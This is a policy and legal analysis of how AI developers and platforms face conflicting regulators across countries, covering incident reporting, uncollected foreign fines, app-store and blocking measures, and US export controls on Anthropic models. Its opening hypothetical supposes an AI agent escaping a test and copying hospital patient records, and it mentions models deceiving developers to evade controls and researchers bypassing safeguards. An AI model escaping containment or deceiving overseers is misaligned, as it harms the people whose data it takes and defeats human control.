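### One break-in under several laws

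Suppose in February 2027 an AI agent built by the hypothetical Delaware developer escapes from a test and copies patient records from a hospital group with clinics in Brussels, Seoul, Mumbai and New York. Nobody is hurt, and the company discovers the break-in from its own logs.

India's CERT-In could expect a report within six hours from the hospital and, if the developer serves Indian users, probably from the developer too. It can also ask for the developer's logs, which companies must keep for 180 days under the Indian directions. If the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer has five days to report it under the EU's Code of Practice. The Korean ministry might learn of it only when the developer next reports on its safety measures, although Korean data protection law would probably require the hospital to report the breach.

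New York and California would probably get no report under their frontier laws. Under both laws, the theft of records counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The remaining possibility is that a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company would have to decide for itself whether an agent that escaped from a test had done that.

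If the break-in also shut down equipment and a patient died, the developer would have to report to New York within 72 hours, to the AI Office within 10 days and to California within 15 days. These periods start at slightly different times. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, New York's when it has enough facts to reasonably believe the incident happened, and the EU Code's when it learns that its model was involved. A careful developer would probably work to the shortest deadline and send all three a similar first report.

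The states let a developer black out parts of what it publishes to protect US national security or to comply with federal or state law, but not to comply with foreign law. Alibaba couldn't cite a Chinese secrecy rule to black out a passage. It would have to argue that it needed to protect a trade secret or its cybersecurity, for example.

Governments that lack a reporting law might get information from those that have one. California can pass incident reports to its own officials and the federal government. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", a phrase that doesn't obviously exclude foreign ones. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share the reports with other American states. Sharing them with the Australian or Canadian government would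 take a separate arrangement, which New York has no obligation to make.

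## What happens when a company refuses a foreign regulator?

Many companies that refuse a foreign regulator pay nothing, but some lose access to the country, as X did in Brazil in 2024. The result depends mostly on what the company has in that country, because its home courts will rarely help a foreign government punish it.

### The fines Clearview AI hasn't paid

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from websites and social media into a database and sells searches of it, mainly to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million for unlawfully collecting Europeans' faces, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million for the same practice. France added €5.2 million after the company ignored its orders. By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of the roughly €100 million, according to the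 Greek newsroom Solomon (2025).

In 2021, Clearview was already claiming that it did not operate in the EU (Fortune, 2021). After the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer said it had no office or customers there and called the decision unenforceable. The legal argument is weak, because EU data protection rules also cover foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, but the prediction that the decision could not be enforced has held up well.

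Clearview appealed only in the UK, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. The Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, and a tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the judges accepted that the law could reach a company abroad, but held that Clearview's activities fell outside its subject matter. Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal did not think a British regulator could police what foreign governments do.

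The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025. It held that selling to foreign police does not take a private company's own data processing outside the law, and sent the rest of the appeal back to the lower tribunal. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal let Clearview take the question to the Court of Appeal in December, so the Commissioner's power to fine the company was still in dispute after three and a half years.

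Clearview gave up more in American courts than it did to foreign regulators. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of lawsuits under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The settlement gave people in the database a 23% stake in the company because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment.

### Why American courts don't collect foreign fines

A foreign regulator that wants to collect a fine from Clearview would have to do so in the United States. In *The Antelope* (1825), a case about a captured slave ship, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it aims to punish a wrong against the public rather than compensate the person injured. A regulator's fine is normally penal. Most US states have a uniform law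 that makes foreign money judgments easier to collect, but it excludes fines.

There is a good reason for the rule against collecting foreign fines. A court that collected every foreign fine would be carrying out policies its own legislature never adopted, and a court that chose among them would have to judge foreign governments. British courts follow a similar rule, so it doesn't benefit only American companies. Treaties could override it, but Katten's *A Byrne storm is brewing* points out that the Hague Convention of 2019 on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters.

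However, an American court might well enforce a foreign judgment on a private claim, such as a Belgian court's award of damages to the family of the hypothetical developer's Belgian user.

American judges can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with the US Constitution. In *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff* (1995), a court in Washington would not enforce a British libel award because it violated the right to free speech. This defense probably matters less to AI developers, since a fine for withholding safety test records has little to do with censorship, and the rule against penal judgments would protect them anyway.

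### 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom

4chan, an anonymous American message board, tried to get a US court to rule on demands from Ofcom, a British regulator, before anyone had tried to collect a fine. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom had asked 4chan for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risks from illegal content, and 4chan provided neither. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties. In 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages.

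The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. According to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*, they argued, among other things, that Ofcom had emailed its demands instead of sending them through the legal assistance treaty between the UK and the US.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without deciding its merits. Foreign governments and their agencies are immune from most lawsuits in the United States. There is an exception for commercial activity, but Contreras held that regulating websites is not commercial. The forums wanted to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", as Curcio (2026) quotes in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. They could raise their objections if Ofcom came to an American court to collect. Contreras added that American courts are "not necessarily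 required to enforce foreign penal judgments". The remark doesn't bind other judges, but it is discouraging for Ofcom.

Ofcom has so far collected little of the money it has fined companies. Griffiths (2026), who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a House of Lords committee in *Online Safety Act* that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by October 2026, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. Griffiths explained that Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs if a company has British assets. Otherwise it has to trace people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the judgment.

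Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, treats this as surrender in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. But the same post reports that Ofcom sent demands to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them Byrne's clients, refused. Although the others may not have complied fully, this suggests that open defiance is rare, even among companies that could probably get away with it.

### Bills that would let companies sue

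Some American legislators want to let companies sue foreign regulators, which Contreras did not let 4chan do. A Wyoming bill of January 2026, the GRANITE Act, would have let people sue foreign states over "foreign censorship laws". It would have required courts to presume such a law unconstitutional unless the regulator proved otherwise, according to Tech Policy Press's *Wyoming's GRANITE Act hints at global speech battle to come*. The bill would also have stopped state employees from helping foreign investigators in cases about protected speech.

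An amended version of Wyoming's GRANITE Act dropped the right to sue foreign states and allowed claims only against Wyoming itself, if the state helped to enforce a foreign judgment (Wyoming Legislature, *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026). The Wyoming House passed the bill 46-12 (Byrne, *Wyoming GRANITE Act PASSES in the Wyoming House of Representatives, 46-12*, 2026), but it had failed by 3 March (LegiList, *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026). Legislators have a similarly limited draft for 2027. West Virginia senators introduced a bill in February 2026 that included the right to sue foreign states.

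These state bills face a problem because federal law decides when a foreign government has immunity, in state courts as well as federal ones. R Street Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* argues that the subject belongs to Congress, which in 2010 barred American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of US protections for speech. Congress now has its own bill called the GRANITE Act. Such laws might help AI developers less than they would help message boards. Many Americans see a rule about what a chatbot may say as censorship, but they don't see a request for a report on a hacking incident that way.

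### Local money, local staff and blocking

Regulators have much more power over what is inside their own borders, as X found in Brazil. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August 2024, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its local representative. This took its staff out of reach, but a foreign company needs a legal representative in Brazil. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X, which had more than 20 million users there.

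He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business that Elon Musk controls, and the court took about R$18 million from X's and Starlink's accounts towards X's fines. Treating the two companies as one group was legally contentious, but it meant X could not avoid paying just by moving its own money.

During the ban, people could still reach X through a VPN, which hides a user's location, although Moraes threatened them with fines of R$50,000 a day. X also reappeared for some users in September when it moved its traffic to a different network provider. But most Brazilians could not easily use it, and millions joined Bluesky, a rival. X then blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid R$28.6 million in fines. The court lifted the ban on 8 October.

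In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment and advertising companies to stop serving it. It can do so only while a breach continues, and an unpaid fine alone is not enough. A site can therefore end the breach by blocking British visitors and leave the fine unpaid. Ofcom suspended its inquiry into Kiwi Farms after the site blocked UK users. Griffiths has suggested that Parliament allow these orders for non-payment alone.

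Blocking a frontier developer's website would not cut off customers who use its models through an API or a cloud company. For example, a bank in São Paulo could keep sending requests to the model from its own servers. However, the bank and the cloud company probably have plenty of assets in Brazil, so a regulator there could order them to stop.

### DeepSeek and the app stores

In late January 2025, just after DeepSeek's chatbot had become hugely popular, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer what personal data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italians had, however, been able to download its app. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already been removed from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people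 who had installed it could often still use it.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with South Korea's privacy regulator. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, appointed a local agent and paused new downloads on 15 February. The regulator later found that the app had been sending users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, without permission. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, rewrote its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April.

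Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek in May to stop sending Germans' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, and in June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Such a notice obliges the two American companies to review the app promptly, but they decide whether to remove it.

App stores are useful to regulators because Apple and Google have too much business in Europe to ignore a German authority. But removing an app from a store doesn't delete it from phones, and people can still use the chatbot through its website. Payment companies give a regulator even less leverage over DeepSeek's chatbot because it is free.

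### OpenAI in Italy

The Garante used its exclusion power against OpenAI in 2023. On 20 March, ChatGPT had exposed the titles of some users' conversations to other users. On 30 March the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company shut ChatGPT off in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check at sign-up, clearer privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training.

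The fine came much later and had much less effect. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for, among other things, training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It also ordered the company to run a media campaign telling the public about AI training. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled both the fine and the campaign order on 18 March 2026.

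The Rome court held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. It did not clear the company of the violations. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the breach happened, but it moved to Dublin in early 2024, which put it under the Irish authority before the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, decided on the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the ruling left no final European data protection penalty standing against a generative AI developer.

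OpenAI escaped the Italian fine by having more presence in Europe. It now answers mainly to one authority, in Dublin, which can collect fines from it there. Clearview has no European office, so every national authority can fine it, but none can easily collect.

Excluding a company also deprives the regulator's own public of its products, and companies know this. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, so it was probably a bargaining move.

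### An Australian order for the whole world

Regulators have less success when they ask a company to change its service in other countries. In April 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, ordered X to remove video of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church. X hid the posts from users in Australia, but Inman Grant wanted them removed worldwide because Australians with a VPN could still watch the video.

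Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court refused in May to keep a temporary worldwide order in place. He thought the Australian law required only reasonable steps, and that letting one country decide what everyone else could see would conflict with the respect states owe each other's laws. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

X did worse in a dispute over information. Inman Grant had fined it A$610,500 in 2023 for failing to answer questions properly about child sexual abuse material. X argued that the questions had gone to Twitter Inc., which no longer existed after merging into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024, and an appeal failed in 2025. The difference matters for frontier developers because a request for documents doesn't change their product in other countries.

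### Arrest on entry

A country can arrest a foreign company's executives when they travel there. French police arrested Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris in August 2024. The accusations included refusing to give investigators information. A month later, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules.

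In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison as a result. The Dutch authority had said it would look into fining Clearview's directors personally. Ofcom warned 4chan that ignoring its information notice could be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, according to Techdirt's *When Trolls Take On Tyrants*.

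The threat of arrest only works on people who want to visit the country, and prosecutors need evidence that a particular person committed a crime. The AI Act provides for fines on model developers, not prison, so an executive who ignored the AI Office could still travel to the EU. India's rules on reporting cyber incidents do allow prison sentences.

### Predicting who complies

A rough comparison explains most of these cases. A company weighs the cost of complying against the expected cost of refusing:

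Expected cost of refusing = chance that the regulator acts × (fine it can collect + local profit lost)

A fine matters only up to the amount the regulator can collect, which can't exceed the value of the company's assets within the regulator's reach. The company can also leave the market and give up its profit there. The table uses invented numbers for two firms facing the same fine, and assumes a ban would last a year.

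| | Large local sales | No local sales |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit in the country | €40 million | €0 |
| Assets within reach | €60 million | €0 |
| Fine | €30 million | €30 million |
| Chance that the regulator acts | 50% | 50% |
| Expected cost of refusing | 0.5 × (30 + 40) = €35 million | 0.5 × (0 + 0) = €0 |
| Cost of leaving for a year | €40 million | €0 |
| Cost of complying | €10 million | €1 million |
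| Cheapest choice | Comply | Refuse |

The firm with no local sales refuses even though complying would cost it a tenth of what it would cost the other firm. Raising the fine to €3 billion would not change its decision. If complying cost the larger firm €100 million, it would refuse and hope the regulator didn't act. But if it were certain that the regulator would act, refusing would cost it €70 million and leaving the market would cost €40 million, so it would leave. A regulator's reputation for following through can therefore matter as much as the size of its fines.

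Clearview fits the second column. It says it has no customers in the EU, and complying would be expensive if, as it claims, it can't tell from a photograph where someone lives. 4chan also fits, since it told the court that it had no presence or operations abroad, and Byrne writes that it has already accepted the consequences of a British block.

The smaller sites that Ofcom fined have responded in three ways. One pornography provider had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). Of the providers that hadn't paid, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing (report quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*). Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. They do fight in court first. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, and lost (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight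 Over Ofcom Data Demands*).

OpenAI's quick compliance in 2023 is harder to explain by its Italian business alone. The company said the later fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. But the changes were inexpensive, and other European regulators were watching. A company in this position has to consider its business in every country where regulators might follow the first one.

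The comparison fits DeepSeek poorly, because the company offered the same free app in Italy and Korea but treated the two regulators in opposite ways. The Italian request may have arrived before the company had anyone to deal with foreign regulators. DeepSeek later offered to warn users more clearly about false answers, and Italy's competition authority closed its case.

### Where the comparison fails

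Leaving a market does little to stop people there from using a model whose weights are public. In the same week that Italy restricted DeepSeek's app, Microsoft and Amazon began offering the company's R1 model from their own data centres, and anyone in Italy could also download the model and run it. This didn't undermine the Garante's restriction, which was about personal data going to China, because a model on an Italian computer sends nothing there. But the same restriction would have done almost nothing for a regulator worried about what the model can do.

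Refusing a regulator can damage a company's reputation and lose it customers, even when nobody collects the fine. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which tend to ask whether a supplier is in trouble with a regulator. Clearview sells mainly to police forces, which evidently have not been deterred. The formula could include customers lost elsewhere, but nobody outside the company could estimate the number well.

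Politics at home can also make refusal advantageous. X had strong commercial reasons to obey the Brazilian court in August 2024, but it held out for more than a month while Musk called Moraes a dictator and American conservatives applauded. An executive who expects that kind of support, or help from their own government, may refuse a regulator even when obeying is the better commercial choice.

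## What if the home government stands in the way?

A developer may be willing to help a foreign regulator, but its own government may forbid it. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models while EU officials were still negotiating for access to one of them.

### The EU asks for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, most of them American, because of the model's hacking ability. European banks and governments worried that attackers would soon have similar tools. By 11 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without getting access, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

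OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its own model for finding vulnerabilities. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, made the offer. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, praised the company's transparency. But he avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had ever requested access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic could lawfully have refused in any case, because the Commission's power to demand access began only in August.

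Anthropic was also under pressure at home. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed giving Mythos to more organisations. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that US officials had considered export controls because Anthropic had given the model to a South Korean telecoms company, but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access. The government hadn't ordered anything at that point, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of Anthropic's reluctance towards the EU came from its own caution and how much from government pressure.

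At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. They had not reached an agreement when the US government intervened.

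### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign national access, even inside the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

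The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the flaws the technique exposed minor and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the one working exploit in the report.

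Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some officials involved apparently came to a similar view. Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that, according to the New York Times, they later regarded the document behind the alarm as misleading. The security case for the order therefore looks weak in hindsight, though the officials had to judge the document quickly.

The Commission responded two days later, when Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). EU officials then negotiated with the White House. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

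French politicians from the far right to the far left said the order proved that Europe depended too much on American technology, and some called it a "kill switch". Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees. He argues that officials wanted the models offline for everyone and first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily. Export control was the strongest legal tool they had, and it distinguishes foreigners from Americans. He still criticises the result, because the order covered a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

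His account of the motive is persuasive, because a government that wanted to favour American users would be unlikely to have accepted a shutdown that affected them too. But ENISA's position would have been the same whatever the motive.

### Did the EU get access?

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, when he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations without a licence (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models but kept the right to reimpose them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the US government (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

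In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised US officials early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious misuse and computing power for their tests. Australia's parliamentary committee recommended similar measures that autumn. Some of Anthropic's promises built on existing cooperation, but the US government got them in under three weeks by threatening prosecution, a threat no foreign parliament could credibly make.

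Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 didn't. The same day, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA had never had access, although some news reports had said that the June order cut it off. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners.

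The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. The agency may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By contrast, it had access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI released it on 3 September.

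The order lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited another ten weeks after it ended, so the order accounts for only a small part of the delay. The rest came from some mixture of slow security talks and Anthropic's need to keep US officials content, and nobody outside the talks can say how much each contributed. The Commission's new enforcement powers may have helped in August, but the Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

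The Commission has since tried to depend less on such negotiations. In July it announced a blueprint for how European organisations should get access to advanced models, and a European capacity to evaluate them from 2027 (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These measures could make the EU a more trusted tester, but they would not override an American export ban.

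### How export controls reach a regulator

US export rules cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Sending a controlled item abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The release can happen in a conversation or through an inspection of documents. If the rules cover a developer's technical files, letting an EU official read them in San Francisco requires a licence just as much as emailing them to the official in Europe.

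Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies that sell to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters weren't new but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for a ban that covered all foreigners.

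It was also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer who sends a prompt to a server in Virginia receives an answer, but not the model. The department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to remote use. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick lifted the controls before the courts could rule on the question.

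Anthropic complied within hours, although it thought the order was a mistake. Few companies would risk prosecution at home to satisfy a regulator abroad, even if the order looked weak.

Export law ordinarily does little to stop an American developer from cooperating with the AI Office. If the hypothetical Delaware developer sends an incident report or lets testers use its model over the internet, it probably needs no licence. Handing over the model's weights would be riskier. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. However, the US government can quickly change the developer's legal position by sending it a single letter.

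### Blocking laws

A blocking law forbids a company to obey a foreign authority or give it evidence. European countries wrote several of the best-known ones, mostly to resist the United States. A French law of 1968, strengthened in 1980, prohibits giving foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information for use as evidence, except through treaty channels. Individuals face up to six months in prison or a fine of up to €18,000, and companies face a fine of up to €90,000. French courts have convicted hardly anyone under the law. The best-known case ended in 2007 with a €10,000 fine for a lawyer.

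A 1980 British law lets ministers forbid companies to comply with foreign trade measures, and a 1996 EU regulation prohibits European companies from obeying certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign regulator's order to hand over personal data generally has no force in Europe unless a treaty supports it. Mistral could therefore tell an American regulator that its home law prevents it from complying, as American developers might tell regulators in Brussels.

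The United States has no general blocking law, but its Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops US service providers from giving the contents of customers' communications directly to foreign governments. Agreements with Britain and Australia allow direct requests in serious criminal cases. The Act's coverage of chatbot conversations is unsettled. If it covers them, the AI Office would find it much easier to get a developer's test results than its users' messages.

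China has the strictest rule of the relevant countries. Under Article 36 of its 2021 Data Security Law, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The authorities can fine violators up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and close their businesses. The AI Office would probably count as a law enforcement body because it imposes fines, but a foreign parliamentary committee is harder to classify.

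China's approval requirement could cover almost everything the AI Office might want from DeepSeek or Alibaba, since Chinese developers keep most of their records in China. The Commission's requests of August 2026 went to companies in Asia, among others, but no Chinese developer is publicly known to have asked for approval to answer. American developers need permission to cooperate only in unusual cases, but Chinese developers may need it every time, which would let the Chinese government decide what European regulators learn about its companies.

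### "My government made me refuse"

A company can argue that its home state compelled it to refuse. American antitrust law recognises this defence if the foreign government ordered the conduct rather than merely allowing or encouraging it. Chinese exporters of vitamin C used it when American buyers sued them for fixing prices. They lost at trial and faced damages of about $147 million, despite a statement from China's commerce ministry that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that judges should consider such a statement respectfully but need not accept it. In 2021 an appeals court accepted that Chinese law had required the conduct and dismissed the case.

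The leading American case on documents is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987). A French-made light aircraft crashed in Iowa, and the injured people asked its manufacturers for documents. The manufacturers replied that the French blocking law forbade them to hand the documents over, and that the Americans should use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for collecting evidence abroad.

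The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that a blocking law does not remove an American court's power to order a party to hand over documents. By five votes to four, it also declined to require litigants to try the treaty first. Instead, a judge should weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether it can be obtained another way, and which country's interests would suffer more.

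Suppose the AI Office asked DeepSeek for the results of its safety tests, and a European judge applied the same factors. The results are central to deciding whether the company complies with the AI Act, and a request that named particular tests would be specific. But the information originated in China, and testing the public model would be a partial substitute, which is easier than usual because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Each state would say its own interest matters more, and judges tend to agree with their own state.

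European judges are not bound by the American factors, but they have heard the same argument. In April 2024 the European Commission raided the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech said that complying would break Chinese law. That August the President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, and was not persuaded that Chinese law left the company no way to comply. Nuctech's appeal failed in March 2025. These rulings were preliminary, but they suggest that a developer can't defeat a European request just by citing a law in its home country.

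Courts are more lenient towards companies that have tried to comply. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), Swiss secrecy laws prevented a company from producing its bank's records in an American lawsuit. It had already obtained and handed over some 190,000 documents. The Supreme Court held that dismissing its case was too harsh a penalty, because the company had been unable to comply and had not acted in bad faith.

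The AI Act has no general exemption for a developer whose own government forbids disclosure. The Code of Practice's national security exception applies to the model report but doesn't cover a demand to test the model. The Commission would have to decide whether to fine a company for obeying its own government. It would probably hesitate if the company could show that it had been refused a licence in writing. The Commission did not have to make that decision in the June episode.

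### American pressure on foreign regulators

Governments can also discourage cooperation without forbidding it. Since early 2025, US officials have done this mainly over Europe's rules for online platforms, and AI developers have been only marginally involved in the dispute.

On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden American technology companies. Five days later the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed eight companies, including Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, for their communications with foreign governments about restricting speech. In August Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen companies by letter that they might break US consumer law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy foreign governments. A few days later Trump threatened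 new tariffs and limits on chip exports.

The threats became more personal in December 2025, after the Commission fined X. The US trade representative named nine European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four run organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The bans would worry European officials who expect to work with American companies later, and that may have been part of the purpose.

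None of these measures forbids a developer from giving a foreign regulator its safety records. Ferguson's letter was about censorship and privacy, and the subpoenas only require companies to reveal what they told foreign governments. A company therefore could not use these measures in Brussels to argue that it was legally compelled to withhold its records. The measures may still lead companies to share less, if their lawyers expect Congress to read what they send to the AI Office.

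American pressure has worked better on taxes than on regulation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has kept the Digital Services Act and fined X under it. It also delayed parts of the AI Act in 2026, but European companies had lobbied for that too, so it is unclear how much American pressure contributed.

### Free speech and discrimination

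American officials make two main arguments against European digital rules. The first is that, through the Brussels effect, platforms may apply the rules on harmful content worldwide, and Americans then lose access to posts that their constitution protects. The second is that the rules treat American companies unfairly. Five of the seven companies with the heaviest duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act are American, and so are the companies that have received the largest fines.

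The Commission replies that the EU has a right to regulate business on its territory, and that its rules cover every company that sells there. The Digital Services Act also applies to the German retailer Zalando and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. On speech, the Commission says that national laws define which content is illegal and that its platform rules mostly concern procedure.

The speech argument has some force against rules about what a chatbot may say but, as with the GRANITE bills, very little against a request for test results or an incident report. The discrimination argument is also weaker for AI. The AI Act's computing threshold falls mainly on American companies because they train most of the largest models, and France's Mistral would have the same duties if one of its models crossed the threshold. A rule can still be unfair if lawmakers chose its threshold to catch foreigners,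 but the AI Act's threshold doesn't fit that theory well, since the Commission can also designate models below it.

It would also be awkward for US officials to call the European questions extortion while their Federal Trade Commission is asking OpenAI and Anthropic similar ones. They might still object if the European Commission opens formal proceedings against the two companies and those lead to a fine.

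### Caught between two orders

A developer that faces conflicting demands has several ways out, though AI companies have tried only some of them.

| Option | Who has tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate with the home government | Anthropic, June 2026 | US officials lifted the order after 18 days, in return for commitments |
| Let the two governments negotiate | Britain and the EU over Mythos; the US and China over audit files | Britain got no exemption and the EU waited until September; the US and China reached a deal in 2022 |
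| Withdraw a product or feature | Anthropic, by switching off both models; Apple in Britain | Users lost the service |
| Disclose a summary | No frontier developer is known to have done this because of a conflict | Untested |
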